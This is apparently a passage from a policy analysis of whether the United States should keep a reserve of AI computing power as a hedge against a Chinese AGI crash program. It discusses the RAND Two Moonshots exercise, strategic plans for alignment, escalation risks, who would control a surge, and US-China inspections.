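The report's technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), does document China's large ambitions. China's 2017 plan aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and state-led investment in chips since 2014 may have reached $197.5 billion. The commission also cited Project 596, the national effort that gave China an atomic bomb in 1964. This is evidence that Beijing wants to lead and has run a crash program before, but not that it had started one for AGI. Chinese officials aimed to raise national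 computing power by about half between 2023 and 2025, a modest goal for a country in an all-out race. The commission found the United States ahead in most of the inputs to AI.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) offered more direct evidence in January 2025. It pointed to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, two national programs that openly aim to reach AGI. The United States had no named national AGI program. But a research institute can pursue AGI without the money and machines of a crash program, and American companies state the same goal.

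Lovely compares the commission's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. New intelligence showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles while the United States had dozens, but the fear had already helped justify a large buildup. The comparison is a reason to demand evidence before racing, though intelligence agencies can also underestimate a rival.

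By March 2026 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission was also worried about competition in the industrial use of AI. *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper by its researchers, argued that open models let Chinese industry use AI with less computing, and that factories using AI generate valuable data. A crash program for AGI would not obviously counter these advantages.

### RAND's Two Moonshots exercise

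Predd and colleagues ran an exercise called Two Moonshots six times to see how officials might respond to a Chinese crash program. According to RAND, players in this series of exercises act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president. A facilitator playing the national security advisor leads the discussion, staff members present options, and the players recommend a course of action.

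Girven, who writes about the series for RAND, reports that its players, including policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders, had spent more than 1,400 combined hours in 52 two-hour sessions, or about 13 players a session. If its sessions were typical in size, Two Moonshots had roughly 80 players in all.

The players first learned from US intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company asked for direct government support because its system had crossed a performance threshold that the company claimed was AGI.

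Many players called for more capital investment and looser energy rules. They also saw opportunities to give AI labs access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. But they disagreed about the overall aim. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's threat to humanity wanted to hinder the Chinese program or speed up American ones. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

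The players could not verify that China's 12-month schedule was realistic or that the American company had AGI. They also could not tell whether the first country to reach AGI would keep its advantage, which determines how long a lag a government can tolerate. Players who expected a lasting advantage favored more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

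The players wanted the government to be able to assess such an advantage quickly, better understand frontier AI at home and abroad, and have an agreed way of working with the companies. These abilities would help a government detect a program sooner or decide faster, but they would not speed up the surge itself.

The measures the players favored would have had trouble meeting the 12-month schedule. A typical American data center takes two years to build, and even xAI, which started with an empty factory, took more than nine months to produce Grok 3. Looser energy rules would therefore help most if the government adopted them before the crisis. Access to data could come sooner if the labs had secure systems and staff with security clearances.

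Girven says the goal of these exercises is preparedness, not prediction. A tabletop exercise is good at revealing questions that experienced people cannot answer. This one could not show how likely a Chinese moonshot is, because the designers wrote one into the script. They also gave the players the intelligence at the start, so the exercise did not test whether the United States would have detected the program. The players did not have to deliver chips or electricity, so the exercise mainly tested how officials make decisions in two hours without real political consequences.

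A variation of the exercise could test the hedge more directly by giving some groups a ready reserve and others none, then showing them all the same ambiguous intelligence. If the groups with a reserve started a surge more often, that would be evidence that having one tempts leaders to use it. CNAS has recommended a scenario exercise on when the United States might intervene against a Chinese AGI effort, which could include this comparison.

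### Which strategy a reserve would serve

How useful a reserve is depends on what the government wants from AI. In a guest post for the AI Futures Project, Marsh describes four strategies, Plans A to D. They differ mainly in who controls development and how much time developers spend on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The last column of the table is an inference from Marsh's definitions.

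| Plan | Who controls development | What they do | What a reserve could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China, under a verified agreement | Slow down together | Insure each side against cheating |
| B | The US government, without a strong agreement | Build a lead of at least a year, then spend it on alignment | Help to extend the lead |
| C | Companies with some concern about alignment | Gather computing to gain time for alignment | Help only if the government lends it to a lab |
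| D | Companies racing each other, with an unconcerned leader | Keep racing | Speed up the race, or help the government take charge late |

Marsh considers Plan A by far the safest and Plans C and D the worst, but thinks C or D is the most likely. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes a related set of plans that allow roughly ten years for safety work under Plan A, one to three years under Plan B, and two to nine months under Plan C.

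Under Plan B, a reserve could extend a lead but not create a long one. If American labs are six months ahead of China and progress continues at the earlier 15-fold yearly trend, they would need about four times the compute to be a year ahead and more than 800 times to be three years ahead, the top of Greenblatt's range. A lead that long would depend on slowing China down, and Marsh's Plan B includes sabotaging Chinese projects.

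Plan A is the hardest case for a reserve. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, which follows this plan, American and Chinese intervention delays superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. Each country would want protection in case the other cheated during those years. But Marsh warns that an agreement could collapse if one side suspected the other of hiding computing power in secret data centers or as loose chips. A reserve could survive under Plan A only if both governments declared it and let inspectors check it.

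The commission's proposal resembles the first half of Plan B because it seeks a lead without explaining how the government would use it. In a comment that Lovely reprinted, the writer Gwern asked what America would do after winning. Gwern predicted that China would see AGI was possible and begin its own crash program, leaving Washington perhaps a year to act. Kuiken acknowledged that AGI carries risks but said he would rather the United States had it than China. A hedge does not answer Gwern's question either, but it gives the government more time to work on an answer.

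### Is the United States holding back?

A hedge assumes that a country has room to speed up, but American companies were already spending heavily in 2026. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, 77 percent more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. The Chinese moonshot in RAND's scenario cost $200 billion, little more than a quarter of that. Not all of the companies' spending was for AI, but they were evidently investing, without any government order, on the scale that RAND's designers imagined for a national emergency.

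More public money would buy little extra capacity within a year, because memory and packaging were already scarce. The government would mostly bid against the companies for the same accelerators. It could still use long contracts to persuade suppliers to build factories, but those would open years later.

The boom also weakens the case for racing. Abraham and colleagues' model assumes that a country can choose between an ordinary and an accelerated pace. If companies are already close to the fastest pace that chips and power allow, Washington gains less by ordering a crash program and has less room to surge later.

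The largest remaining gain would come from concentrating compute. If five labs had equal amounts and the government gave all of it to one lab for a single training run, that lab would have five times as much. On the 15-fold trend, that equals about seven months of growth. But the other four labs would have to stop most of their work, and the calculation assumes that the government could connect all those machines well enough for one run. For the United States, then, a reserve would mostly consist of agreements made in advance about who gives up machines and who receives them.

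In another sense, the labs are holding back, because Anthropic has paused pretraining and OpenAI's safety monitoring uses roughly 20 percent extra compute. Officials in a panic might see dropping these precautions as an easy way to surge, but 20 percent more compute is worth less than a month of progress at the same trend, which is too little to justify running dangerous models with less supervision.

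### A rival may answer with its own reserve

Beijing could reasonably see American stockpiles and standby contracts as preparation for a race. American analysts have made the same inference from China's empty data centers.

A reserve threatens China less than a crash program that has already begun, but China could respond with a reserve of its own. In the earlier example, China's program takes 24 months. The United States takes six months to detect it, three to decide and 24 to surge, and can tolerate a lag of three, so the hedge fails by six months. If both countries build reserves that save 12 months, the United States needs 6 + 3 + 12 = 21 months but has only 12 + 3 = 15, so the hedge still fails by six months. The warning time also falls from 18 months to six, which leaves much less time for diplomacy or for correcting a mistake.

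The United States therefore gains only to the extent that its reserve saves more time than China's. It could reduce the threat by preparing sites and power but leaving out the chips. Filling such a site could take eight months or more, which would give Beijing a chance to see the work but would also slow the American response.

Marsh argues that a stronger American fallback could push Beijing toward a deal, but this applies mainly when Beijing is stalling. If both governments already want a deal, making a race less dangerous for America could narrow the range of terms both would accept.

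The public Chinese reaction to the commission's report helps little in judging these effects. *US report on China slammed* (Xu and Yang, 2024), in the state-run China Daily, reported that experts thought the document made Washington look weak and defensive. Those experts were reacting mostly to the commission's trade measures, and Chinese security officials might take actual preparations more seriously.

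### Leaders may use a reserve too readily

The case for a hedge assumes that leaders will use the reserve only when a rival is racing. If they might also use it by mistake, the hedge is worth less. In the opening example of racing and hedging, the hedge gained 10q − 2, where q is the probability that the rival races. A mistaken surge against a rival that was holding back would cost about as much as racing from the start, a net loss of 30. If f is the chance that leaders make that mistake when the rival is holding back, the hedge gains:

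10q − 2 − 30f(1 − q)

When the rival is equally likely to race or hold back, a hedge gains three if leaders never misuse it. The gain falls to zero if they would misuse it one time in five.

The military has rarely activated the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, but presidents have invoked the Defense Production Act far more freely, including for energy projects that had little to do with an emergency. One reason may be that calling up airliners immediately disrupts airlines and costs the military money, while the burden of a priority rating falls largely on other customers. The charge for each use and the staged release suggested earlier for standby contracts would therefore help restrain leaders too.

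### Who would control a surge

A government that could move most of the country's AI computing to one project would have unusual power over its own citizens as well as over China. Marsh warns that leaders could claim they need exclusive access to the strongest models for strategic reasons, and that openness would slow the country down.

In *USG Role in Advanced AI Development*, forecasters gave a combined 34 percent chance to five ways the government might lead the first project to build an advanced system they called AIR-10. If a government-led project came first, they saw a 46 percent chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control it, which implies about a 16 percent chance overall. They gave only 3 percent to the government legally compelling a company to build the system, so a consortium or an ordinary contract could concentrate control without emergency powers.

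Keeping AI in private hands does not remove the danger, because lab leaders can also act in secret, and Marsh thinks much of the risk comes from them. Marsh proposes a joint congressional committee on AGI with its own expert staff and the power to subpoena lab leaders, possibly limited to two years. Such a committee could also oversee a reserve. Congress could let the president activate a small part of it without a vote, require a vote for the rest, and make every activation expire unless Congress voted to renew it. These votes would slow decisions, so Congress would need to agree on the procedure before a crisis.

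### Testing a reserve

A reserve may also fail when the government needs it, as the Stinger production line did. Drills are the obvious answer, and they are fairly cheap compared with the reserve. At the earlier illustrative price, using 100,000 accelerators for two weeks costs about $31 million. However, a large unannounced drill would look much like the start of a crash program. Washington could tell Beijing the date and size beforehand, as countries often do with military exercises, but Beijing would have to believe the notice.

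### What the US-China dialogue could change

On September 25, 2026, after President Trump met President Xi, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The incident channel could help after an accident, but neither side would learn from it how many accelerators the other had or what the other was training.

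Inspections would affect the hedge more directly. In the earlier example where the hedge fails, the United States could close the six-month gap if inspections cut detection time from six months to one and agreed triggers cut decision time from three months to two. Better information would also help Washington choose its policy. In the opening example, where China is equally likely to race or hold back, hedging gains three points compared with doing nothing. If the United States knew in advance which China would choose, it could race only when necessary and gain an average of ten points.

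Marsh proposes starting with shared information about AI progress and checks on each other's large data centers. Washington could also begin a registry of AI chips without waiting for China, using intelligence agencies abroad and its existing legal powers at home. CNAS wants AGI discussed through diplomatic channels with China. RAND researchers think cooperation would benefit both countries but would require deliberate diplomacy.

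The cheapest reserves would be the hardest to inspect. Inspectors could count idle accelerators at a declared site and confirm from their low power draw that nobody was using them. Under a standby right, accelerators stay in ordinary commercial use, and inspectors would struggle to tell whether they were serving customers or preparing for a surge. Each government might also hide part of its reserve, because revealing all of it would help a rival plan around it. Marsh expects inspection to get harder with every year of delay, as China makes more of its own chips and the world's stock of computing grows.
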